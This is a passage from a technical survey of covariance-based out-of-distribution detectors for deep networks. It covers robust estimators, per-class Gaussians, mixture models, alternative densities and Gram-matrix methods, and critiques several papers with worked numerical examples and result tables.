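Deleting the directions that held the last 1% of the variance lowered the AUROC at every stage of the network. Keeping only those directions barely lowered it, and slightly improved the summed score. Keeping only the smallest 0.01% of the variance, which left about 16 of 272 directions at the seventh stage, still gave an AUROC of 89.6%. Defect-free products vary in position and lighting, whereas a defect may change features that normally hardly vary.

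This agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that much of the detector's success comes from low-variance directions. ReMaD uses a 99% cutoff, and the same cutoff did harm on MVTec AD, so we cannot judge from the share of variance alone whether a direction is safe to delete. That depends on the network and the kind of OOD input. Without OOD examples to check, shrinkage is safer because it limits the weight of low-variance directions without removing them.

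Deleting the low-variance directions does bring the false alarm rate closer to the predicted rate. Rippel and colleagues enlarged the training set with altered copies of its images, then set a threshold from the chi-squared distribution that should have rejected 4.6% of normal images. With EfficientNet-B0, the detector rejected 19% when it used all directions, 10% when it used only those with the largest variance and 30% when it used only those with the smallest. The low-variance directions thus contributed both the useful signal and much of the estimation error.

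### Outliers in the training data

Talur and colleagues call their estimators robust, meaning that they remain stable with few samples. In statistics, an estimator is robust if a few extreme samples cannot distort it. Shrinkage is not robust in this sense, because it starts from the ordinary sample covariance.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a standard robust method that estimates the mean and covariance from the subset of $h$ samples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume the samples fill, so the method looks for the most compact group.

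In one dimension, the determinant is the variance. The values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 20 have a mean of 3.3 and a variance of 57, so the last value has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 4.9. The outlier enlarges the variance, which reduces its own distance. If $h=5$, MCD keeps the first five values, which have mean 0 and variance 2, and the squared distance of the last value becomes 200.

When the number of features $d$ is large, the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator needs a lot of data. The covariance matrix of any subset of $d$ or fewer samples has a determinant of zero, so the criterion can't be used to choose between such subsets. MCD also leaves out as many as half of the samples, which increases sampling error.

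#### Adversarial text

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) uses MCD to detect texts in which an attacker has replaced a few words to fool a classifier. The task differs from OOD detection, but the detector is nearly the same. It fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to the BERT or RoBERTa features of each class and flags texts with a low likelihood.

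The covariance estimates had eigenvalues as small as $10^{-12}$, and plots of the features showed many outliers. Yoo and colleagues first reduced the 768 features to 100 with kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear form of rank reduction, and then applied the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator with slightly more than half the samples.

Across 22 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the average AUROC was 89.6% with the ordinary estimate, 92.9% after rank reduction, and 93.8% after adding MCD. Most of the gain came from rank reduction. Adding MCD raised AUROC on 18 of the 22 combinations, with the largest gains on short film reviews, and lowered it slightly on the other four, all from a news dataset.

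#### Contamination and heavy tails

MCD is best suited to contamination, where some training samples do not belong to the ID data. Another option is to remove such samples before estimating the covariance. *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* (2022) does this for industrial photographs, then uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because the cleaning leaves fewer images.

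Heavy tails are a different problem, because the extreme samples are genuine ID inputs and similar ones will appear at test time. In the earlier example, 90% of images have standard deviation 1 in every direction and 10% have standard deviation 3, so the ordinary variance is 1.8. If a robust method left out all of the wide images, the variance would be 1, and every distance would grow by a factor of 1.8. The order of the inputs wouldn't change, so the FPR95 would stay at 100%. A robust covariance helps detection only if the extreme samples distort the relative variances of different directions.

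### Tyler's estimator

Tyler's estimator is designed for data in which each sample has its own scale. For centred features $x_i$, it is the matrix $T$ that satisfies

$$T=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top T^{-1}x_i},$$

with its trace fixed, because the equation determines $T$ only up to a constant factor. One starts from the identity matrix, computes the right-hand side, rescales it, and repeats until the result stops changing.

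The denominator is the sample's own squared Mahalanobis distance, so distant samples get less weight. Making a residual ten times as long multiplies its contribution to the ordinary covariance by 100 but doesn't change its contribution to Tyler's estimator, because the factor of 100 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Tyler's estimator depends only on the directions of the residuals, so it resembles L2 normalization. Its first step, starting from the identity, gives $d$ times the covariance of the residuals after each is divided by its norm. Unlike Mahalanobis++, which divides the original feature vector by its norm, Tyler's estimator normalizes after subtracting the class mean. It therefore suits the model $z=\mu_c+r\,g$, in which a random scale $r$ applies only to the deviation from the mean. Mahalanobis++ handles this case poorly when the class mean has a large norm compared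 with the deviations.

However, Tyler's estimator changes only the covariance. The test image's residual keeps its full length, so an ID image with a large $r$ still gets a large distance and raises the threshold. Normalizing the test residual as well would remove this effect, but the detector could then no longer recognise OOD inputs by their distance from the class mean.

Tyler's estimator is still subject to ordinary sampling error. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) applied it to simulated data from a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The resulting Mahalanobis distances were much closer to those from an ordinary sample covariance in the Gaussian case than to those from the true matrix. The estimator removed the effect of the heavy tails but not the error from a limited sample. It also needs more samples than dimensions,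 so it cannot replace shrinkage in few-shot problems.

No one appears to have published a test of Tyler's estimator for OOD detection on deep features. The case for using it is that its model resembles the heavy tails researchers have measured.

### A different covariance for each input

All of these methods compute one covariance from the training data and use it for every test input. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* instead adjusts the matrix to each input. It argues that outliers in the training set inflate the variance in some directions, which makes the detector less sensitive to OOD inputs that deviate in those directions.

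The method normalizes all features and computes the shared covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from the residuals around the class means. For a test feature $f$, it takes the part $f_r$ that lies in the directions of lowest variance. It then subtracts $f_rf_r^\top$ from the covariance before inverting it, and leaves the main directions alone because they carry information about the classes. With the residual $r=f-\hat\mu_c$, and apart from a final square root, the new distance is

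$$r^\top(\hat\Sigma-f_rf_r^\top)^{-1}r=D_c(f)-\frac{(f_r^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}r)^2}{p-1},\qquad p=f_r^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}f_r .$$

The right-hand side follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of a matrix after a change of rank one.

This equation does not fit the stated argument well. Lower variance should increase the distance, and it does when $p<1$. But the paper measures values of $p$ far above 1 on ImageNet. At those values, the subtraction removes more variance than there is, which gives the adjusted matrix a negative eigenvalue. The matrix is then no longer a covariance matrix, and the distance becomes smaller. The paper proves a condition under which the result is at least not negative.

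When $p$ is large, the new distance is almost the same as if the detector rescaled $f_r$ by whatever factor brings the input closest to the class mean. Suppose that two low-variance directions have standard deviation 0.05, the class mean has coordinates $(0.15,\,0)$ in them, and the other directions contribute 100 to the distance. An input with $f_r=(0,\,0.3)$ has a plain distance of 145 and a new distance of about 108. Doubling $f_r$ raises the plain distance to 253 but leaves the new one at about 108. The adjustment thus acts as a second normalization, applied only to the low-variance directions.

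This is surprising because the paper also reports that OOD features tend to have larger norms in those directions, and the adjustment largely discards that difference.

#### Results and ablation

The results are good on some networks, and the ablation shows which steps are responsible. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over six OOD sets, as components are added to the method.

| Detector | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ViT, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
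|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 47.6% | 58.1% | 27.1% | 80.6% |
| Normalized features | 18.9% | 35.8% | 33.2% | 60.4% |
| Adding the adjustment for each input | 17.5% | 36.6% | 32.3% | 61.8% |
| Adding the within-class covariance | 16.4% | 30.2% | 27.1% | 60.5% |
| Limiting the adjustment to low-variance directions | 14.6% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 51.8% |

The second and third rows appear to use a covariance that includes the differences between classes. The adjustment itself changed the FPR95 by less than 1.5 points on every network. Normalization accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR, and the within-class covariance accounts for most of the rest on CIFAR-100. Only ResNet-50 gained much from limiting the adjustment to low-variance directions.

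The ablation omits Mahalanobis++, which uses normalized features and the within-class covariance without the adjustment, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment adds to that simpler method. The adjustment could add very little on DenseNet with CIFAR-100 and on the ViT.

On other networks, the full method lowered the FPR95 from 73.9% to 68.3% for a DeiT and from 39.3% to 38.2% for DINO, a transformer trained without labels. For SwinV2-B, the FPR95 hardly changed, from 52.1% to 51.9%. This small change is odd because the method begins with normalization, which greatly helped SwinV2-B in Müller and Hein's experiments. The two studies used different OOD images and may have used different checkpoints.

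## Separate covariances and mixture models

The corrections so far keep one covariance matrix for all classes. If the classes really differ in spread, a more direct correction is to give each class its own. For a class with mean $\mu_c$, covariance $\Sigma_c$ and share $\pi_c$ of the training images, the Gaussian model then gives

$$-2\log\big(\pi_c\,p(z\mid c)\big)=(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c)+\log|\Sigma_c|-2\log\pi_c+d\log 2\pi .$$

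The first term is the Mahalanobis distance under the class's own covariance. The second, the log-determinant, is the sum of the logarithms of the covariance's eigenvalues. It penalises wide classes, whose probability is spread thinly over a large region. The third term penalises rare classes. If all classes share a covariance, the log-determinant is the same for each and drops out. When the covariances differ, it can make a class other than the nearest one the most likely.

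Suppose a narrow class has mean 0 and variance 1, a wide class has mean 8 and variance 9, and an input lies at 2.2. The distances are $2.2^2=4.84$ to the narrow class and $5.8^2/9\approx3.74$ to the wide one. The log-determinants are 0 and $\log 9\approx2.20$, so the totals are 4.84 and 5.93. The wide class is nearer, but if both classes are equally frequent, the narrow one is 1.7 times as likely. If the wide class had ten times as many images, the third term would lower its total by 4.6 relative to the narrow class's, making the wide class more likely.

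A detector can set its threshold on the distance alone or on the whole density. A threshold on the distance rejects the same share of every class, while one on the density gives the smallest possible acceptance region for a given ID acceptance rate. If the two means are far apart, a 95% threshold on the distance accepts everything within 1.96 of the narrow class's mean and 5.88 of the wide class's mean. A 95% threshold on the density changes these limits to 2.30 and 5.27, which makes the total region slightly smaller but rejects about 2% of the narrow class and 8% of the wide one. With the shared covariance, the limit calculated earlier was 4.9 around both means.

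In many dimensions, differences in the log-determinant can be much larger than the variation in distance. Suppose that one of two equally frequent classes has 35% more variance in each of 1,024 directions, the typical mismatch in SwinV2-B after normalization. Its log-determinant is larger by $1024\log1.35\approx307$, while the distances of class members have a standard deviation of only 45. Leaving out the constant, members of the narrow class score about 1,024 and members of the wide class about 1,331. The threshold that accepts 95% of class members is then near 1,390. The detector therefore accepts an input at distance 1,350 from the narrow class, even though this is seven standard deviations above that class's average.

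Separate covariances also need far more data. One covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, so the 1,000 matrices for ImageNet's classes have about 525 million. ImageNet's training features contain about 1.3 billion numbers, which is 2.5 per entry for separate matrices and 2,500 per entry for a shared one. With that little data per class, distances to new ID images are about five times too large.

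### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known detector of this type. It fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained network, which takes a single pass through the training set because each image's label determines its Gaussian. The score is the total density, $q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,q(z\mid c)$, and a low density indicates an unfamiliar input.

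Summing over classes instead of taking the best one makes little difference. On the scale of the formula above, the sum can lower the score by at most $2\log C$, which is 13.8 for 1,000 classes. The larger changes come from the separate covariances and the log-determinant.

DDU also changes how the network is trained. Mukhoti and colleagues want to avoid feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs, so that no density model could tell them apart. Their remedy combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual block adds its input $x$ to a learned function $g(x)$, and spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L<1$, the triangle inequality gives

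$$(1-L)\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\|(x_1+g(x_1))-(x_2+g(x_2))\|\;\le\;(1+L)\,\|x_1-x_2\| .$$

With $L=0.5$, two different inputs to the block stay at least half as far apart as they were. A map with both upper and lower limits on how much it changes distances is called bi-Lipschitz. *probly* (2026) describes DDU's feature map as approximately bi-Lipschitz, which is generous. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts the DDU code and training procedure, sets the limit per layer to 3. At that value the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that different inputs stay apart.

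The table gives AUROCs for DDU, the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax probabilities, and the entropy of an ensemble's averaged probabilities. The ensembles have five networks on CIFAR and three on ImageNet.

| ID data and network | OOD set | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
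| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 50.7% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet-O | 50.4% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet-O | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.9% |

On CIFAR, one DDU network roughly matched five ordinary ones. The ImageNet rows are harder to interpret because ImageNet-O consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which puts any score based on softmax probabilities at a disadvantage. An AUROC of 59–63% is also poor.

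VGG-16 has no residual connections, and its near-chance result fits the argument about feature collapse. In a smaller test that also fits the argument, feature density separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing better with a spectrally normalized ResNet-18 than with VGG-16 or LeNet. But these networks differ in much more than how they treat distances, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

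The main results show that the full method works, but they don't include a shared-covariance Mahalanobis detector on the same networks, so we can't tell from them whether separate covariances contributed.

### The same model on ImageNet

Müller and Hein tested a Gaussian mixture modeled on DDU's on their 44 ImageNet networks, using normalized features and no special training. Its mean FPR95 over the five OOD sets was 56.3%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++ and 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis. On NINCO, its mean FPR95 was 61.0%, compared with 42.9% for Mahalanobis++. The mixture did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 networks and beat plain Mahalanobis on only three.

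Estimation noise is an obvious possible explanation, and the published results allow a rough check. The networks differ in their number of features, but each ImageNet class has, on average, about 1,280 training images or fewer per covariance matrix. If noise is the cause, the mixture should do worst on the networks with the most features. The table groups the networks by feature dimension and gives the factor by which sampling error would inflate Gaussian distances to a class.

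| Features | Networks | Inflation factor | Mixture | Mahalanobis++ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 2 | 1.2 | 56.2% | 48.1% | 8.1 |
| 384 | 5 | 1.4 | 53.0% | 41.0% | 12.0 |
| 768 | 13 | 2.5 | 53.5% | 35.8% | 17.7 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 5.0 | 51.0% | 29.6% | 21.4 |
| 1,152 to 2,048 | 12 | over 10, or singular | 66.1% | 34.7% | 31.4 |

The gap grows steadily with the number of features. The last row includes four ResNets on which the mixture did especially badly, but without them the gap is still 28 points. The pattern also holds within the EVA02 family, where the gap rises from 6 points at 192 features to 22 at 1,024. It does not hold for the DeiT3 models, so the number of features is not the only influence on the gap.

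Noise can't be the whole explanation either. With 192 features, each class has more than six images per dimension and the inflation is mild, yet the mixture is still 8 points worse.

The log-determinant could also explain the gap. Differences in it grow in proportion to $d$, while the spread of ID distances grows only with $\sqrt d$, so this explanation also predicts a larger gap in wider networks. The log-determinant should matter most where the classes differ most in spread. But among the six 768-feature networks for which Müller and Hein report the variance-deviation score, the gap is only loosely related to that score. The gap is 27 points for the miil ViT and 14 for DeiT3-B, although DeiT3-B's classes differ more in spread. This is weak evidence against the log-determinant as the main cause.

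None of the networks were trained with DDU's spectral normalization, which could matter too. But Mahalanobis++ worked well on the same features, so feature collapse cannot have erased the difference between ID and OOD images. The non-Gaussian tails within classes would remain whichever covariance the detector used, and a noisy class covariance might make them do more harm to detection.

No one has tested these explanations directly on ImageNet. Shrinking each class covariance towards the shared one would show how much of the loss comes from noise, and dropping the log-determinant would show how much comes from that term. Müller and Hein did neither, and their description of the mixture mentions no regularization. Their result is strong evidence against using the unmodified mixture at this scale, but much weaker evidence against class covariances in general. This is especially so because Maciejewski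 and colleagues found that class covariances beat a shared one by almost 8 AUROC points in one CIFAR-10 test, with about four times as many images per class as ImageNet.

### Several components per class

One Gaussian per class is also wrong if a class contains distinct subgroups. Suppose that half of a class lies around $-5$ and half around $5$, each with standard deviation 1. A single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 26, so it rates an input at 0 as perfectly typical, although that input is five standard deviations from both groups. A mixture of $K$ Gaussians can represent the gap:

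$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1 .$$

The labels do not include an image's subgroup, so fitting the mixture requires an iterative procedure, expectation-maximization (EM). EM starts from an initial guess, often from k-means clustering, and alternates between two steps over the $n$ images of the class.

1. The expectation step computes the probability that image $i$ came from component $k$:

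$$r_{ik}=\frac{w_k\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)} .$$

2. The maximization step refits each component with these probabilities as weights. With $n_k=\sum_i r_{ik}$,

$$w_k=\frac{n_k}{n},\qquad \mu_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}z_i,\qquad \Sigma_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top .$$

For example, if two equally weighted components have means 0 and 4 and variance 1, a sample at 1 belongs to the first with probability 98%, so it counts almost entirely towards that component's new mean.

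No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the training data, but EM may stop at a poor solution, so people usually run it from several starting points. A component can also shrink onto a few images. The determinant of its covariance then approaches zero and the likelihood grows without limit, so some regularization is necessary. With 1,024 features, any component with fewer than 1,025 images has this problem, and an average ImageNet class has too few images to give two components that many each.

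A common way to choose $K$ is to minimize the Bayesian information criterion, which is $-2$ times the log-likelihood plus $\log n$ for every parameter. Another full Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions adds about 526,000 parameters. To lower the criterion for a class of 1,280 images, it would have to raise the log-likelihood as much as shrinking the spread fourfold in every direction would, so the minimum will practically always be at one component. Components that share a covariance are more realistic, since each adds only a mean and a weight. One can also choose $K$ by the likelihood of held-out ID images, which needs no OOD data.

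Müller and Hein's study compares different numbers of clusters only for SSD+, whose clusters all share one covariance. Its FPR95 was 66.0% with 100 clusters, 65.7% with 500 and 67.8% with 1,000, so the number of clusters hardly mattered. But none of these settings has more clusters than ImageNet has classes, so they do not test whether splitting classes into subgroups helps.

Subclasses are most plausible when labels are coarse, as in the version of ROSTD that merges 12 request types into three. A classifier trained to give one answer for a whole class can do so without keeping its subgroups apart, so modeling them may help less in the penultimate layer.

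### Class covariances in a classifier

Separate covariances have worked, with heavy regularization, in another task, where a network must learn new classes over time without keeping old images. In *FeCAM*, Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a network on the first classes, freeze it, and describe each later class only by the mean and covariance of its features.

With a network trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes, Euclidean distance to the class means classified those classes very well. On the other 50 classes, which the network had never seen, Mahalanobis distance was far more accurate than Euclidean distance. The features of these unseen classes also had a larger and more varied spread. This matters for OOD detection because OOD inputs are, in effect, from classes the network has never seen.

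FeCAM applies a square root to each feature, shrinks the class covariance so that it has an inverse, and then divides every entry by the standard deviations of its two features:

$$\hat\Sigma_c(i,j)=\frac{\Sigma_c(i,j)}{\sigma_c(i)\,\sigma_c(j)} .$$

The last step sets every diagonal entry to 1. Goswami and colleagues introduce this step because distances to a wide class and a narrow class would otherwise not be comparable.

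The derivation drops the log-determinant in going from the Gaussian density to the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which is valid only if all the covariance determinants are equal. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the determinants more similar but doesn't equalise them, because they still depend on the correlations between features. For two features, the determinant after division is 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9 and 1 if they are uncorrelated.

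The division also discards how much each feature varies within a class, which is much of what separate covariances are supposed to capture, and keeps only how the features vary together. With a single feature, the matrix becomes the number 1 for every class, and FeCAM's distance is the plain squared difference from the mean. In the earlier example, the input at 2.2 would have distances of 4.84 and 33.6, as if both classes had variance 1.

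Goswami and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several continual-learning benchmarks, so class-specific correlations evidently carry usable information even with 500 images per class. These results can't show whether the correlations help OOD detection, because a classifier only has to rank the classes for one image, whereas a detector has to compare the best scores of different images against one threshold.

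### Replacing the Gaussian

#### Student's t for heavy tails

Another option is to keep the means and a covariance-like matrix but change the shape of the density. The multivariate Student's t density with $\nu$ degrees of freedom is

$$p(z\mid c)=\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu+d}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)(\nu\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma_c|^{1/2}}\left(1+\frac{D_c(z)}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+d)/2},$$

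where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $D_c(z)$ uses the matrix $\Sigma_c$. A smaller $\nu$ again means heavier tails. Avidan and colleagues measured tails of roughly this kind, so the t density should describe deep features better than a Gaussian.

A distribution that fits the features better does not necessarily give a better detector. If all classes share $\nu$ and $\Sigma$, the highest class density under the t distribution decreases as the smallest Mahalanobis distance increases. With the same means and matrix as the ordinary detector, the t density therefore ranks inputs identically and gives the same FPR95 and AUROC, although it would give more realistic probabilities for distant inputs.

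The ranking can change through the fit. Maximum likelihood for the t density gives each training image the weight

$$u_i=\frac{\nu+d}{\nu+D_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the image's distance from its own class mean. With $\nu=5$ and $d=1024$, an image at distance 1,024 gets a weight of 1, and one with three times the usual deviation in every direction gets 0.11. This is almost the same weighting as in Tyler's estimator, and it has the same limitation, because extreme images still raise the threshold. Separate matrices or separate values of $\nu$ would change the ranking more, at the cost of extra estimation noise.

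#### Von Mises–Fisher densities for unit vectors

L2-normalized features lie on a sphere, where the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) density is the standard bell-shaped model. *MARVEL* (2026) uses it for training sets with very unequal class sizes, in which feature norms often reflect how common a class is. The density of a unit vector $x$ is

$$p(x\mid\mu,\kappa)=\frac{e^{\kappa\mu^\top x}}{Z_d(\kappa)},\qquad Z_d(\kappa)=(2\pi)^{d/2}\,\kappa^{1-d/2}\,I_{d/2-1}(\kappa),$$

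where the unit vector $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ is the concentration and $I$ is a modified Bessel function. In 1,024 dimensions, a $\kappa$ of about 680 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5 between the features and their mean direction.

For unit vectors, $\|x-\mu\|^2=2-2\mu^\top x$, so the vMF density is a Gaussian with variance $1/\kappa$ in every direction, restricted to the sphere. For each class we estimate only a direction $\mu$ and a number $\kappa$, so there is little estimation noise. If every class has the same $\kappa$, the best class is the one whose $\mu$ has the largest cosine with $x$. If $\kappa$ varies between classes, the score also has a term in $\log Z_d(\kappa)$, where $Z_d(\kappa)$ is the normalizer. This term corresponds to the log-determinant in the Gaussian score.

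The vMF model's drawback is that it has no covariance. This seems to outweigh its benefits on ordinary ImageNet networks, where a plain cosine score almost always did worse than Mahalanobis++. The vMF density makes more sense if training gives the features the shape it assumes.

SIREN (Du and colleagues, 2022) does this for networks that locate objects in images. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes an additional loss that pulls each object's normalized feature vector towards a prototype direction for its class, so that each class forms a compact cluster on the sphere. The method updates the prototypes during training and detects unknown objects in the resulting feature space.

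*ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for such training, but also shows that compact clusters on the sphere can help one detector and not another. The paper compares ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-100 with CIDER, whose loss is also based on the vMF model, and with the supervised contrastive loss. A nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 46.2% with CIDER and 56.7% with the contrastive loss. The Mahalanobis detector did not improve; its average was 67.3% with CIDER and 66.6% with the contrastive loss.

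#### ConjNorm

Peng and colleagues' own method replaces the Gaussian by a whole family of densities. They start from the exponential family, in which the density of class $k$ has the form

$$p(z\mid k)=\exp\{z^\top\eta_k-\psi(\eta_k)-g_\psi(z)\}$$

with a parameter vector $\eta_k$ and a convex function $\psi$. A known theorem rewrites any such density with a Bregman divergence, a generalised squared distance built from the convex function $\varphi$ that is conjugate to $\psi$:

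$$p(z\mid k)=\exp\{-d_\varphi(z,\mu_k)-g_\varphi(z)\},\qquad d_\varphi(z,\mu)=\varphi(z)-\varphi(\mu)-(z-\mu)^\top\nabla\varphi(\mu).$$

ConjNorm uses $\varphi(z)=\tfrac12\|z\|_q^2$, where $\|z\|_q=(\sum_j|z_j|^q)^{1/q}$ and $q=p/(p-1)$. Choosing a density then means choosing $p$. At $p=2$ the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance. At $p=2.5$, $q$ is about 1.67, and a vector with many moderate activations has a larger $q$-norm than a vector of the same Euclidean norm with a few large ones. For example, $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,2,2)$ both have Euclidean norm 4, but their $q$-norms are 4 and about 4.6.

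The theory does not fully support the score, because Peng and colleagues drop $g_\varphi(z)$ by treating it as a constant. This term is the same for every class but can vary with $z$, like the term that cancels in a softmax classifier, and a detector needs it. It is constant in the Gaussian case $p=2$, but they give no reason why it should be constant for other values of $p$.

They also have to estimate each class's normalizing constant $\int e^{-d_\varphi(z,\mu_k)}dz$. They average over a random 10% of the training features and describe the estimate as unbiased. It would be unbiased only if the training features covered the space evenly, which clustered features do not.

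The detector still did well on convolutional networks. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Detector | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | MobileNetV2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 31.4% | 55.4% | 87.4% | 63.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17.4% | 41.5% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| ReAct | 26.5% | 62.3% | 31.4% | 45.0% |
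| ConjNorm | 13.9% | 28.3% | 26.5% | 37.0% |

The improvement of 28.19 points on ImageNet over the "current best method" reported in the abstract is the gap to nearest neighbours on the ResNet-50. In the same comparison, the gap to ReAct, which caps large activations before computing the energy score, is 4.9 points. The average reported in the text for MobileNetV2 is 21.51%, but the four individual results average 37.04%.

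Peng and colleagues also used OOD data to select $p$. They searched values between 1 and 3 with Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary OOD images, after removing classes that overlapped with the ID data. They chose 2.2 for CIFAR-10, 2.5 for CIFAR-100, and 1.5 and 1.8 for the two ImageNet networks. The Mahalanobis detector has no comparable tuning.

The ConjNorm paper found that $p=2$ was not the best value on CIFAR and takes this as a sign that the Gaussian assumption is too narrow. But $p=2$ gives a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so the result is little evidence against a Gaussian with an estimated covariance. The gain in AUROC was also small on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ConjNorm on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 75.9%, against 75.6% for nearest neighbours, and a worse FPR95, at 84.9% against 83.3%.

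## Gram matrices and other alternatives to the smallest Gaussian distance

Most of the detectors so far judge an input by how well its penultimate features fit the density of a class. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019; later presented at ICML 2020) describes a detector that uses no density. It records the range of certain statistics at many layers for the training images of each class, then flags an input whose statistics fall outside the range for its predicted class. If a network classifies an image as a dog, for example, the activations in its intermediate layers should resemble those for the training images of dogs.

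### What a Gram matrix records

A convolutional layer has several channels, and each one responds to some pattern at every position in the image. Let $F$ hold the activations of one layer for one image, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. The Gram matrix is $G=FF^\top$, with entries

$$G_{ij}=\sum_x F_{ix}F_{jx}.$$

An off-diagonal entry is large if channels $i$ and $j$ are both strongly active at the same positions. A diagonal entry is the sum of one channel's squared activations.

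The formula for a Gram matrix looks like that of a covariance matrix, but it sums over positions within one image, whereas the Mahalanobis detector's covariance averages over training images. Each image therefore has its own Gram matrices. A Gram matrix is also computed without subtracting a mean.

A Gram matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, because shuffling the positions leaves it unchanged. It is therefore a common way to represent the texture or style of an image.

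### The algorithm

Sastry and Oore extend the Gram matrix to higher orders $p$:

$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\Big(\sum_x F_{ix}^{\,p}F_{jx}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Order 1 is the ordinary Gram matrix. At higher orders, the positions with the strongest joint activation dominate the sum, and the root returns the result to the original scale. Sastry and Oore added these orders because many tiny activations in an OOD image could otherwise add up to a normal-looking value. They use orders 1 to 10. The detector works as follows:

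1. Compute the Gram entries of every training image at every layer and order.
2. Group the training images by predicted class, and store the minimum $m$ and maximum $M$ of each entry in each class.
3. For a test image, look up the ranges of its predicted class. An entry $v$ inside its range has a deviation of zero. Its deviation is $(m-v)/|m|$ if it is below the range and $(v-M)/|M|$ if it is above.
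4. Add up the deviations in each layer to get $\delta_l$.
5. Divide each $\delta_l$ by its average over held-out ID images, and sum over the layers:

$$\Delta=\sum_l\frac{\delta_l}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{val}}[\delta_l]}.$$

The detector rejects the image if $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The division in the last step prevents layers with many channels from dominating the total.

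Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions. For one image, channel A has activations $(2,0,1)$ and channel B has $(2,3,0)$. The order-1 entry for A and B is $2\cdot2+0\cdot3+1\cdot0=4$. The table lists all entries for orders 1 and 2, with invented ranges for the predicted class.

| Entry | Order | Value | Range in the class | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 1 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 0 |
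| A with B | 1 | 4 | 5 to 10 | 0.20 |
| B with B | 1 | 13 | 4 to 10 | 0.30 |
| A with A | 2 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 7 | 0 |
| A with B | 2 | 4 | 4 to 8 | 0 |
| B with B | 2 | 9.8 | 3 to 8 | 0.23 |

Channel B is too strong for this class, and the two channels overlap too little. The deviations add up to 0.73. If held-out ID images deviate by 0.1 on average at this layer, the layer contributes 0.73/0.1 = 7.3 to the total.

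### Ranges instead of a Gaussian

The method does not need a covariance matrix, so it avoids the problems of inverting one. It also does not need real or artificial OOD images to weight the layers.

Sastry and Oore compared the ranges with a Gaussian version, which stores the mean and variance of each entry and adds up the squared standardised deviations. This amounts to a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance. For ResNets and DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the average FPR95 was 4.3% with ranges and 10.1% with the Gaussian version, excluding the pairs of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. They attribute the difference to the entries not being Gaussian, which causes the Gaussian version to give low probabilities to ID images as well as OOD ones.

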